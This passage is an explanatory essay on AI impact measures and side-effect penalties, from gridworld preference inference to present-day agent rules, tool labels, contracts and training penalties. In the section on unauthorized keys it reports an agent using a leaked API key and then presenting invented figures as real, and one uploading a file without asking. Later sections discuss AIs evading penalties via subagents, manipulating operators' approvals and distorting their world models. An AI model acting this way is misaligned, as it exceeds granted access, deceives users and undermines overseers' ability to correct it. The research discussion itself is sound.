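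A deeper limit is that people don't always get what they want. A successor to this work gives the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that inferred his preferences from the room might conclude that he likes it messy. The inference would be worse where the people affected had little say in how things were arranged, as in a prison, whose state is much better evidence of what the governor wants than of what the prisoners want.

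### Learning the features as well

The designers gave the robot a perfect model and a short list of features, which no robot would have in an ordinary house. If the list had included only carpets and doors, the robot could not have represented Alice's concern for vases, however carefully she had walked around them.

The successor, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), replaced the handmade list with features that an autoencoder learned from the agent's experience, much as one had supplied the auxiliary reward for AUP in SafeLife. The researchers also stopped listing every possible past, which is feasible only in a small grid. They trained one network to infer what a person had probably just done and another to infer the previous state. The algorithm can work backwards from the present by alternating between the two.

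In the vase example, suppose the algorithm assumes that the owner wants the vase broken. When it runs backwards from a room with an intact vase, the vase is intact throughout. When it runs forwards from that past, a person with the assumed goal breaks the vase. Because the two histories differ, the algorithm lowers the value it gives to a broken vase and repeats the process until they match.

The researchers tested the method on simulated bodies in a physics simulator, including a two-legged figure called a cheetah. They gave the algorithm a few snapshots, sometimes only one, of a skilled performance, such as the cheetah balancing on its front leg. The agent could often work out how the cheetah had got into that position and reproduce the skill. These experiments test whether an agent can infer what someone was trying to do, whereas sparing a vase requires it to infer what someone was trying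 not to disturb, which usually leaves less evidence.

The researchers still had to make some choices after removing the list of features. They could not let a network learn both the features and their values from a single state, because it contains too little information. The network might have given the maximum reward to the exact state it had observed and none to any other. A robot with that reward would try to keep everything as it found it, like the one that broke the toy train to stop it from moving.

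The autoencoder therefore has to find the features first, without any evidence about what the person values. It keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the agent's experience. A wedding ring on a kitchen table makes little difference to most reconstructions, so the features might leave it out. In that case, the robot couldn't learn how its owner feels about the ring.

### Asking people which features may change

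A robot can also ask people which features of its surroundings it may change. In 2018 Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed minimax-regret querying for a robot that has permission to change some features and is unsure about others. Because people have limited patience for questions, the method chooses the question that minimizes the robot's worst-case loss.

Suppose the robot already has permission to take a slow route worth 2 points. A route across the carpet is worth 8 and a route that requires moving a box is worth 6, but the robot doesn't know whether Alice allows either, and it can ask about only one. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that she says no but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then takes the slow route and misses 6 points. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that she says no but would have allowed the box. The robot then misses only 4 points, so it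 should ask about the carpet.

This method uses a person's time well and lets the person affected decide what matters. It also answers both halves of Lindner's objection, at least in principle, since Alice can refuse the poison and allow the battery. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it needs a list of features, as the first version of learning from Alice's room did, which adds to the designer's work. If the robot's description of the room contains only carpets and boxes, it will never ask about a vase.

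Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed in 2020 that an agent should learn a separate reward function for negative side effects, instead of mixing them into the task reward. The agent then minimizes side effects while staying close to its best possible task performance. If the best route scores 10 and the designer will accept a loss of 1, the agent chooses the least harmful route that scores at least 9. This replaces a hard-to-interpret weight with a limit that a designer can understand. It also puts the task first, so the agent will break the vase if every route that scores at least 9 breaks it.

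An impact measure could help to decide when a robot should ask a person for guidance. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the task reward and the penalty conflict. The designer would then judge whether the change was good or bad, and the measure would only have to detect that it was large. This still depends on how the measure defines size. If it uses mass, the system running the chemical plant will ask for permission to release a tonne of oxygen before it asks about a kilogram of poison.

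## How present-day AI agents are told what to leave alone

The agents in those experiments moved around grids and simulated rooms. Companies now deploy language-model agents that read files, run commands, send emails and spend money on a user's behalf. The developers of these agents also have to decide what the agents should leave alone, and they mostly do this by naming specific things, such as payments, permissions and other people's files.

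The rules developers give agents about what to leave alone are good evidence of what developers find worth specifying, but little evidence of whether a neutral measure could work, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to deploy one. A developer who has a month to stop an agent from deleting a customer's emails will write a rule about deleting emails, however promising a general theory of impact may be.

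### Norms in developers' documents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document describing how the company's models should behave, includes a principle called "Control and communicate side effects". Examples in the October 2025 version include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, gaining wider access to data and delegating work to another agent. Even generating text can count, since it uses the user's time and money. The list leaves out air currents and processor heat, although everything the model does changes them.

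Parts of the principle would suit a neutral measure. OpenAI wants the agent to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, to back up data before an irreversible step, and to plan for being shut down halfway, much like Turner's 2018 requirements. An agent can do all this without knowing whether anyone values a particular file. But OpenAI also wants it to avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting negative outcomes that the user may not have intended to allow. To recognize a negative outcome, the agent needs to know something about what people want. OpenAI tells it to start by assuming that users have goals similar to those of an average, reasonable person.

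The user supplies the rest by agreeing on a scope with the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a hotel near Canary Wharf, a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Once the user agrees, the agent must stay within these limits even if exceeding them seems better for the user. The agent and user only have to settle the few changes that matter for one trip, whereas the designer of an impact measure would need a rule covering every possible change.

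OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, moving the side-effect principle from the "root" level, which users and outside developers cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision also gives clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regretted the demotion but noted that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, the change made no functional difference given what users could already do.

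Waiving the principle may matter more to people outside the conversation. Under the 2025 version, agents were supposed to limit disruption to non-users as well as users, so a user who waives the principle may be giving up a protection that partly belongs to other people. Root-level rules, such as those against breaking the law, still apply.

The revised document is organized around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA compares the document with the written "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses to guide its models. In thezvi's view, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Neither approach is neutral. If anything, relying on an agent's character requires a better understanding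 of values than a list of side effects does, because the agent has to work out which changes matter. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what its agents do.

### Labels on tools

A developer can also label each tool instead of leaving the agent to work out which actions have side effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets the provider mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world. A tool is idempotent if repeating a call with the same inputs changes nothing further, and open-world if it deals with outside entities such as websites. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) points out that the specification calls these labels advisory, and cites a census of 98,291 registered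 tools that found the labels common but too coarse to show what a call does.

Even idempotence, which looks like the most neutral of the four, depends on how the tester describes the results. Anyone can test it by making the same call twice and comparing the results. Cancelling an order a second time doesn't change the order, but it may add an entry to the server's log. Idempotence is also a poor guide to harm, since Kovalenko and Redchych class cancelling an order as both idempotent and destructive.

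Deciding what is destructive takes more judgement. In their scheme, a "write" is a change that the agent can correct later, while a "destructive" action can't be taken back because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They draw this line "by consequence, not by mechanism". Sending an email adds only one message to the mailbox, but they call it destructive because the recipient has read it. Moving a calendar event is an ordinary write, even though moving it back won't undo changes other people may have made to their day to fit the new time. Whoever writes the labels has to decide which of these consequences count.

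Each label comes with a rule, such as reading the current state before writing or getting the user's confirmation before doing anything destructive. Before training, one small model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in a test. After training, small models asked first when they used familiar tools, but they did so much less often with the unfamiliar tools of an online shop. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. The models had apparently learned to be careful with particular tools rather than with irreversible actions in general, so this kind of training leaves gaps much like those Arbital warned of in lists of prohibitions.

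### Components named in a contract

The most explicit list of protected variables comes from insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action before it acts. The insurance contract designates parts of the outside world, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect only if it meets two conditions:

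- It changes what is likely to happen to at least one designated component, compared with doing nothing.
- The agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself, within limits of time and cost that the contract sets.

A change to anything else does not count, however large it is.

The contract also sets a safe default for each action, which serves as the baseline for the charge. Instead of sending an email, the agent could save a draft, and instead of deleting a database table, it could record a proposal to delete it. The charge is the risk of the action minus the risk of the default. If paying an invoice carries a risk of 120 and drafting the payment for approval carries a risk of 20, the charge is 100, and an agent with a budget of 250 can make two such payments before it has to fall back on a draft or ask a person. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge,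 so it can't pick the comparison that makes the agent look safest.

Chen also proves that an agent can't reduce its total charge by splitting an action into smaller ones, provided that they fall within the same category in the contract. Suppose the total charge for payments adding up to E is E²/100. A single payment of 100 incurs a charge of 100. Ten payments of 10 incur charges of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. If the insurer charged for each payment as though it were the first, the total for all ten would be only 10. The contract has to specify which payments are counted together, for instance those that one company makes in one week.

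This approach is not neutral, and Chen does not claim that it is. Its advantage over a designer's private list is that the parties can read the contract and argue about it. People outside the contract cannot, although the agent's mistakes may affect them too.

### Penalties for breaking rules

Other researchers also use a penalty, as the early impact measures did, but tell the agent more directly what to avoid. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that phone companies on a customer's behalf. An agent that calls outside business hours or skips an authentication step may still get a refund, so rewarding only the result won't discourage these violations. In their method, a program checks each action against fixed rules, subtracting points for forbidden actions and adding points for required ones. The agent still earns a reward for completing the task.

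The penalty can teach the agent even when the agent fails every attempt at a task. During training, the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from the attempts that score above or below the average. Without the penalty, four failed attempts would all score 0 and the agent would learn nothing. If two of them lose a point for running a destructive command, the average falls to −0.5, and training makes that command less likely.

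Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer. Their small language model broke the rules an average of 3.71 times per episode without the penalty and 0.66 times with it. It completed about 12% of tasks without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Since the model rarely succeeded either way, the test is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's task completion. The violation counts also exclude any harm that nobody had written a rule for.

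The model took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty and about 4 without it, so the penalty did not make it passive. But in a separate test with the penalty and no reward for success, the agent stopped completing tasks in every run, as one would expect from Shah's constant penalty. Li and Shi therefore advise developers to penalize only what an agent does, never its failure to make progress. An inaction baseline makes a similar distinction between acting and failing to act, though Li and Shi's reason for it is practical.

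Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put a penalty in the agents' instructions instead of their training. In their scenario, two agents work on the same codebase, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns. The request should go through a reviewer, who has stopped responding. The owner can make the change anyway as a favor, but the obvious way breaks an absent team's service. A more careful change would work for everyone.

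In one case, the file lists the message channels as email, push and SMS. Adding "chat" at the front changes the other channels' numerical codes and breaks another team's alerts, while adding it at the end does not. Both edits add one word to one line, so a measure based on edit size would score them the same.

Under the penalty, both agents lose 10 points for every test of the absent teams' services that fails. This reduced the share of favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of tasks in which the owner did a favor from 77.5% to 70.5%. Choudhury and colleagues also tried automatic reports on what had broken in the previous task, without any loss of points. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the percentages correspond to these numbers:

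| Condition | Favors | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Points deducted for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report naming the failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also identifies the exact item responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by making agents cooperate less. This was probably the smaller part of the effect, because harmful favors fell by 34 while the total number of favors fell by only 14. The more detailed report prevented almost as much harm as the penalty and left the agents more willing to help. Some of the penalty's effect may also have come from information, since the agents facing it were told how many tests had failed.

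All three interventions rely on tests that encode what the absent teams need. A more neutral rule is to edit only what the agent's own task requires, which an agent can do without knowing about the other teams. When Choudhury and colleagues gave agents this rule in a separate experiment, the share of tasks with a favor fell from 86% to zero. The owners still completed all their tasks, but the agents that needed help completed none. This is the trade-off Shah expected, though the missing reviewer made it unusually severe. When a reviewer was available throughout and the rule was not given, the agents that needed help completed 93% of their tasks and no favors occurred.

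### Who chooses the scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* stays closer to AUP, but its penalty uses scores from any set of overseers in place of the auxiliary rewards:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a in state s, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. An overseer can be another language model, a simple formula or anything else that produces a number.

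Suppose an agent can apply one of two repairs to a program, and the baseline is to leave the program alone. One overseer rates security and gives the untouched program 5, repair A 1 and repair B 9. The other counts edited files: none for the baseline, one for A and six for B. The penalty for A is 4 + 1 = 5, and the penalty for B is 4 + 6 = 10. Repair B improves security but gets twice the penalty of repair A, which weakens it, because the formula, like AUP's, counts gains as well as losses.

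The formula alone is therefore neither value-laden nor value-agnostic. A rating of harm contains a great deal of information about what people want, while a count of edited files contains none. The designer picks the overseers and the baseline action, which may be the least harmful action by some known standard. AUP's designers could at least try drawing auxiliary rewards at random. But a random score for each possible repair would have no connection with what the repair does, so a designer who scores repairs has more reason to choose the scores deliberately.

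### Using somebody else's key

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unwanted behaviour by its models, some of which involved almost no physical change. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model searched public repositories, found an exposed API key (a code that gives a program access to an online service) and used it without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented some and presented them as real.

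A request made with someone else's key is physically almost the same as one made with a key the user supplied. Either way, a small amount of data moves and a server may add a line to its log. Kovalenko and Redchych's scheme would class fetching the figures as a read, which by definition changes nothing. Chen's contract could designate security permissions, but using a key does not change who holds permission. AUP might penalize the agent for obtaining a key that opened up many new possibilities, but the penalty would be the same if the user had supplied that key.

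The same difficulty would arise if an agent opened a stranger's medical record. The record would not change, but the patient would object to someone else seeing it. A designer could try to keep the measure neutral by counting everything the agent learns as a change. The measure would then penalize the agent for opening the medical record, but also for reading a public web page, which users often ask it to do. To tell the two apart, the agent needs to know which information people want to keep private, or at least who has permission to see it.

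A rule about permission might be simple enough to avoid being value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense. An agent can check whether its user gave it a key without understanding why the owner wants the data kept private. People's wishes would still influence the agent through the permissions they set, much as Alice's did through the state of her room, but the designer would not have to list everything worth protecting.

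However, permissions are an imperfect record of those wishes. A leaked key may work for anyone who finds it, so the agent can't treat access as proof of consent. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the owners edited only files they had permission to edit but still broke other teams' services.

In another of OpenAI's cases, a model was asked a question about large lakes. It found the correct answer by running a program, but it had been told to give a source it could cite from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that without asking the user. Uploading a list of lakes is unlikely to hurt anyone, while uploading a list of patients would be a serious breach of privacy. A measure that counted the amount of data published would penalize both uploads equally if the files were the same size.

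## What an impact measure is for if it contains values

Turner gave two reasons for requiring neutrality in his 2018 list. First, an AI that had learned exactly what people want would avoid harmful side effects without a penalty, so an impact measure is insurance in case value learning fails. If the measure also relies on value learning, it may fail in the same cases. Second, a measure that could reliably tell good changes from bad ones would already solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, so its designer would hardly need a penalty. Both reasons are good, but they count against some measures that contain values much more than others.

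### Insurance that fails at the same time

Suppose one system in ten has a serious mistake in its learned goal, and one in ten has a serious mistake in its list of protected variables. If the mistakes are independent, only one system in a hundred has both. If they always have the same cause, one in ten has both, and the list gives no protection against a mistaken goal.

The source of the list therefore matters more than whether the list contains values. Suppose a company trains a household robot on feedback from people without pets, and the robot learns a goal that gives no value to a hamster. If the company uses the same feedback to learn what the robot must leave alone, the hamster will be missing from that list. An employee writing the list by hand might remember animals, but one who has never owned a pet might not. A value-agnostic penalty on irreversible changes could protect the hamster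 even if nobody thought of it.

Turner argued that a measure relying even partly on a rough picture of human preferences must be wrong at least to the extent that the picture is wrong. This seems too strong, because harmful plans usually disturb several things at once. Naiff and Goel give the example of the Moon disappearing, which people would consider a huge impact mainly because of its effects on other things they care about. Similarly, if the robot plans to fumigate the house, the measure may penalize the plan because air quality is on its list, even though the hamster isn't. A gap in the list does harm only when the agent can damage the missing thing without disturbing the things on the list. A weak agent will seldom do this by accident, but a strong one may search for such plans because they carry a low penalty.

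### Size without direction

Turner's practical reason applies only to a measure that indicates which changes are good. Suppose a hospital's AI has a measure that adds 1 for every death the AI causes and subtracts 1 for every life it saves. An agent that minimized this number would try to save as many lives as possible, so the measure could serve as its goal. Now suppose the measure adds 1 in both cases. An agent that minimized this number would do nothing. The second measure still contains a value judgement, because somebody chose to count lives instead of dust, but it doesn't distinguish a cancer cure from a war, so it comes nowhere near solving alignment.

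People may also find it easier to agree on how large an impact is than on whether it is good. Naiff and Goel suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, but not on whether it was desirable. Naiff and Goel propose using the highest estimate when people disagree about size. If one neighbour rates felling an old tree at 2 and another at 9, the AI uses 9. This works well enough for two neighbours, but in a country of millions somebody will object strongly to almost anything, so the AI can do very little unless the designer decides whose objections to ignore.

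### How wrong a list can be

Krakovna replied to Turner in 2019 that neutrality isn't important in itself, and that an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a method for learning human values in general. She thought the algorithm that inferred Alice's wishes from her room already met this standard, because it learned what was effectively an impact measure without asking anyone. Another possibility was to give AUP auxiliary rewards for a broad sample of things people care about and hope that these would protect the rest. She expected choosing these rewards to be difficult, but probably easier than learning human values in full.

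Her standard is plausible partly because a penalty can tolerate larger errors than a goal, as Barnett argued in his reply to riceissa. Naiff and Goel explain why. Suppose the designer forbids any action with an impact above 10. Making tea has a true impact of 3, flooding the kitchen 40 and burning down the house 4,000. A measure that scores them 3, 25 and 60 is very wrong about the fire, but it still allows the tea and forbids the other two. If it overestimates the tea at 12, the owner goes without tea, which makes the AI less useful but not dangerous.

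This tolerance depends on using a fixed limit. If the agent instead subtracts the penalty from its task reward, with a weight of 1, a task worth 100 points would justify a fire scored at 60, but not one scored at 4,000.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected in 2019 that adding a slightly wrong impact measure could make an agent more dangerous. The AI that cured cancer and then killed people to keep the death rate steady is an example, because without the penalty it would have had no reason to kill them.

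How often this happens probably depends on the baseline, since a stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for offsetting. The agent may still choose a worse method for its task, as the chemical plant did when it released poison instead of oxygen. It may also act now to make later penalties smaller, like the AI in Arbital's example that takes control of the weather. But a mistake in the list is less likely to make the agent start a harmful project of its own.

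Demski preferred to limit how hard an agent pursues any goal. One design that does this is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best plans in some collection instead of always taking the best one. If one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and the agent picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 100. In the appendix to the first essay of *Reframing Impact*, Turner (as TurnTrout) replied that more of the plans may be catastrophic if the agent is already powerful. He also asked where the collection comes from. One proposal is to learn it from what people do, but people's actions depend partly on their values, so a quantilizer built this way isn't value-neutral either.

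### Four uses

In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) observed that researchers disagreed about what impact measures were supposed to achieve. He distinguished four possible uses, partly because he suspected that some critics were faulting the measures for failing at things they were not designed to do.

The first use is as a regularizer, a term that discourages a machine learning model from drawing extreme conclusions from limited data. Barnett imagined an AI that is still learning what people want. At first, a strong penalty restricts it to small jobs such as laundry and dishes. The penalty weakens as the AI gathers evidence, and eventually the AI might run a company. Barnett didn't expect this to happen, but his example shows how a penalty could be useful even to an AI whose goal is roughly right. The penalty could contain values without much risk, as long as they didn't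 come from the same evidence that the AI is still unsure about.

A penalty could also make training safer. A model may develop goals that its designers didn't intend, and a limit on its impact might keep it from doing serious damage before the designers notice those goals. They could remove the limit before releasing the finished model. Barnett found it hard to say how to attach a penalty to a goal that forms inside a model. If someone solved that problem, a list of protected things might be quite easy to write, because the designers built the test environment and know what it connects to.

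The third use is to limit an AI with a narrow job, such as an oracle, which only answers questions. The penalty would discourage the oracle from reshaping the world while answering. The case for neutrality is strongest here, because the designers may have no confidence that the AI understands human values at all. But a narrow job also makes it easier to list what matters, as OpenAI's example of the business trip to London showed. Barnett worried that AI systems without a penalty would outcompete those with one. Turner feared that, in a world where people could build powerful AI but not align it, the arrangement would end the first time someone dropped the measure or set it too loosely.

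The last use Barnett gives for impact measures is to help researchers think more clearly. He found it enlightening to distinguish a large change in the world from a large change in what people are able to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, which fits the second kind of change better. Using an impact measure this way doesn't require anyone to choose which variables to protect, but it also doesn't restrain an AI.

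### Showing people the largest effects

Arbital suggests two ways to use an impact measure even if nobody can define acceptable effects without values. In the first, the operators approve a few expected consequences in advance, and the AI minimizes all other effects. For a cancer cure, they might approve patients feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. In the second, the operators see all of a plan's large effects, sorted by size using the measure, and decide which are acceptable.

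The measure has to do much less under this second method. It doesn't have to distinguish a cure from a war, because the operators will see both at the top of the list and can easily tell them apart. Checking a false alarm takes them a few minutes, so the designer can set the measure to report too much.

Suppose a plan has 10,000 predicted effects and operators have time to examine only 100. If the first 9,000 are air currents, they will never reach the one that matters. They could tell the AI to leave out air currents, but then the list might also omit a cloud of poisonous gas. Sorting effects by size is useful only if the measure already ranks the things people care about fairly high, so it still needs some values or a very good substitute for them.

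The operators also have to understand what they are approving. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI may foresee long-term effects that people don't. A new regulation could appear third on the list, accurately described, and the operators might approve it without realizing it will leave them dependent on the AI. Arbital adds that an AI could gain by persuading its programmers to approve more consequences, or by looking for consequences they would approve by mistake. The designer would have to make sure the AI had no preference about what the programmers approve.

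The labels that tell present-day agents when to ask avoid the problem of ranking air currents, but leave gaps wherever nobody has marked anything.

### Neutral between different goals

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different use, based on value-neutrality. He calls a method of pursuing goals value-neutral if it serves different goals about equally well. If a hundred groups with different goals each received an AI that used such a method, none should gain resources or influence at the expense of the others just because the method suited its goal better. "Value-neutral" in this sense differs from "value-agnostic", which describes how a measure is defined.

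To test for this, Hubinger adapted AUP's formula. He compares how much a method would help each goal, relative to doing nothing, and takes the standard deviation, which is a measure of how unequal the gains are. Suppose two AI systems can help with three goals:

| Goal | Gain from system A | Gain from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a company's sales | 10 | 30 |
| Improve its customers' health | 10 | 0 |
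| Preserve a local language | 10 | 0 |
| Total change | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 14 |

A penalty on the total change, like AUP's, treats the two systems alike. A does better on Hubinger's test, because B would shift the world towards whatever raises sales. Hubinger worried that AI might be better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, and so let those goals crowd out the other things people value. His worry resembles Christiano's fear of a gradual loss of control. The crowding out could happen even if every AI tried to do what its user asked.

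The test for value-neutrality has to depend on values if its purpose is to protect human values. Someone has to supply the goals to compare, and Hubinger acknowledged that they should include everything people care about. He listed removing this requirement as future work. A commenter also pointed out that some goals are much easier to advance than others. No AI can help someone who wants perpetual motion machines, so if that goal is on the list, even a perfectly fair system will appear biased. Leaving it out seems reasonable, but preserving a language may also be harder than raising sales, and the designer has to decide how much of the difference in progress to attribute to the AI.

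### Why Hubinger doubted the safeguard

Hubinger was responding to Turner's claim in *Reframing Impact* that an impact measure might be the first proposed safeguard to stop a powerful agent with a flawed goal from ruining things, without requiring any assumptions about that goal.

Hubinger's doubts begin with the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective. Designers usually put an impact measure into the training objective, so it won't do much to restrain a model that has learned to pursue something else. Changing the objective might happen to produce a better model, but Hubinger thought it would be hard to know whether it had.

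This weakens Turner's strategic argument for neutrality. A neutral penalty and a value-laden one both fail if the model ignores the training objective, so neutrality doesn't protect against that kind of failure. Protection would have to come from outside the objective, such as from a separate program that blocks actions or an inspection of the model's internal workings. Hubinger considered such inspection, but thought it more promising to look for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, than for low impact.

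An impact measure could still improve the objective itself. Hubinger objected that the measure would have to cover basically everything people might care about, and he didn't see what it would then add. His objection is convincing if the measure has to make the objective completely safe. Krakovna's standard is lower, and a partial list that prevents the worst accidents could meet it.

### Changes of mind and lasting doubts

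In 2019 Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. He had seen a note by Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's work but thought they were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. Habryka said he would probably not have supported a grant of that size if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work. He later praised the explanation in *Reframing Impact* for giving him a new perspective on alignment, but he didn't say that he now expected impact measures to work.

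Another participant, Vaniver, answered that dividing a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately. Suppose an AI believes a plan is worth 500 points when it is worth 5, and the measure correctly sets the penalty at 50. The AI goes ahead because its mistaken goal outweighs the accurate penalty. A fixed limit on impact would block this plan, so the objection is weaker against limits than against penalties. Vaniver still saw some value in the research, because asking people how two situations differ, instead of which is better, might be another way to teach an AI what matters to them.

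In an August 2019 comment on Barnett's article, Turner wrote that his list of requirements should no longer guide the field, although he thought Shah's three conditions were about right. He suspected that people who argued about requirements had different purposes in mind. He proposed starting instead with how designers work. They give an AI a goal, watch what it does and correct the goal if necessary. This process can fail if the AI has made the right goal much harder to achieve or has gained enough power to resist correction. Turner wanted designs that would naturally avoid both problems.

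In the same discussion, Turner called it a mistake to introduce AUP with a penalty that covered every possible goal. The essential idea was an agent that does its job without gaining or losing power. For example, an agent that makes paperclips could be penalized whenever it becomes more or less able to make them. This needs no list of things people value, but it does not directly protect a vase that has nothing to do with paperclips. In July 2020 Turner added a note to the original list saying that he no longer endorsed using it to grade impact measures, but this is not a claim that a neutral measure is impossible.

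Naiff and Goel went further in their 2023 review and concluded that the concept of low impact should derive from human values. They suggested asking people to rate the impact of an AI's actions and training a separate model on the ratings. The AI would first learn how the world works. The designers would then keep that knowledge fixed while they trained the impact model, so that new knowledge didn't distort what it rated as a large impact. They warned that the AI might learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings, and left open whether impact is easier to learn from people than values are.

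They also identified an advantage of protecting particular things. AUP penalizes an agent for gaining power, but the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a second agent, outside its control, that gains the power instead, because the first agent's own abilities need not change much. A measure that tracks the population or the air pressure in Dhaka would register the damage whichever agent caused it.

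Naiff and Goel still considered low impact a promising route to safe AI, at least in the medium term, but thought researchers had neglected a problem that affects neutral and value-laden measures alike. An AI calculates its impact using its own model of the world, so it may have an incentive to change that model until a harmful plan appears harmless. Even a measure that lists every person on Earth won't protect them if the altered model predicts that they will be unharmed.
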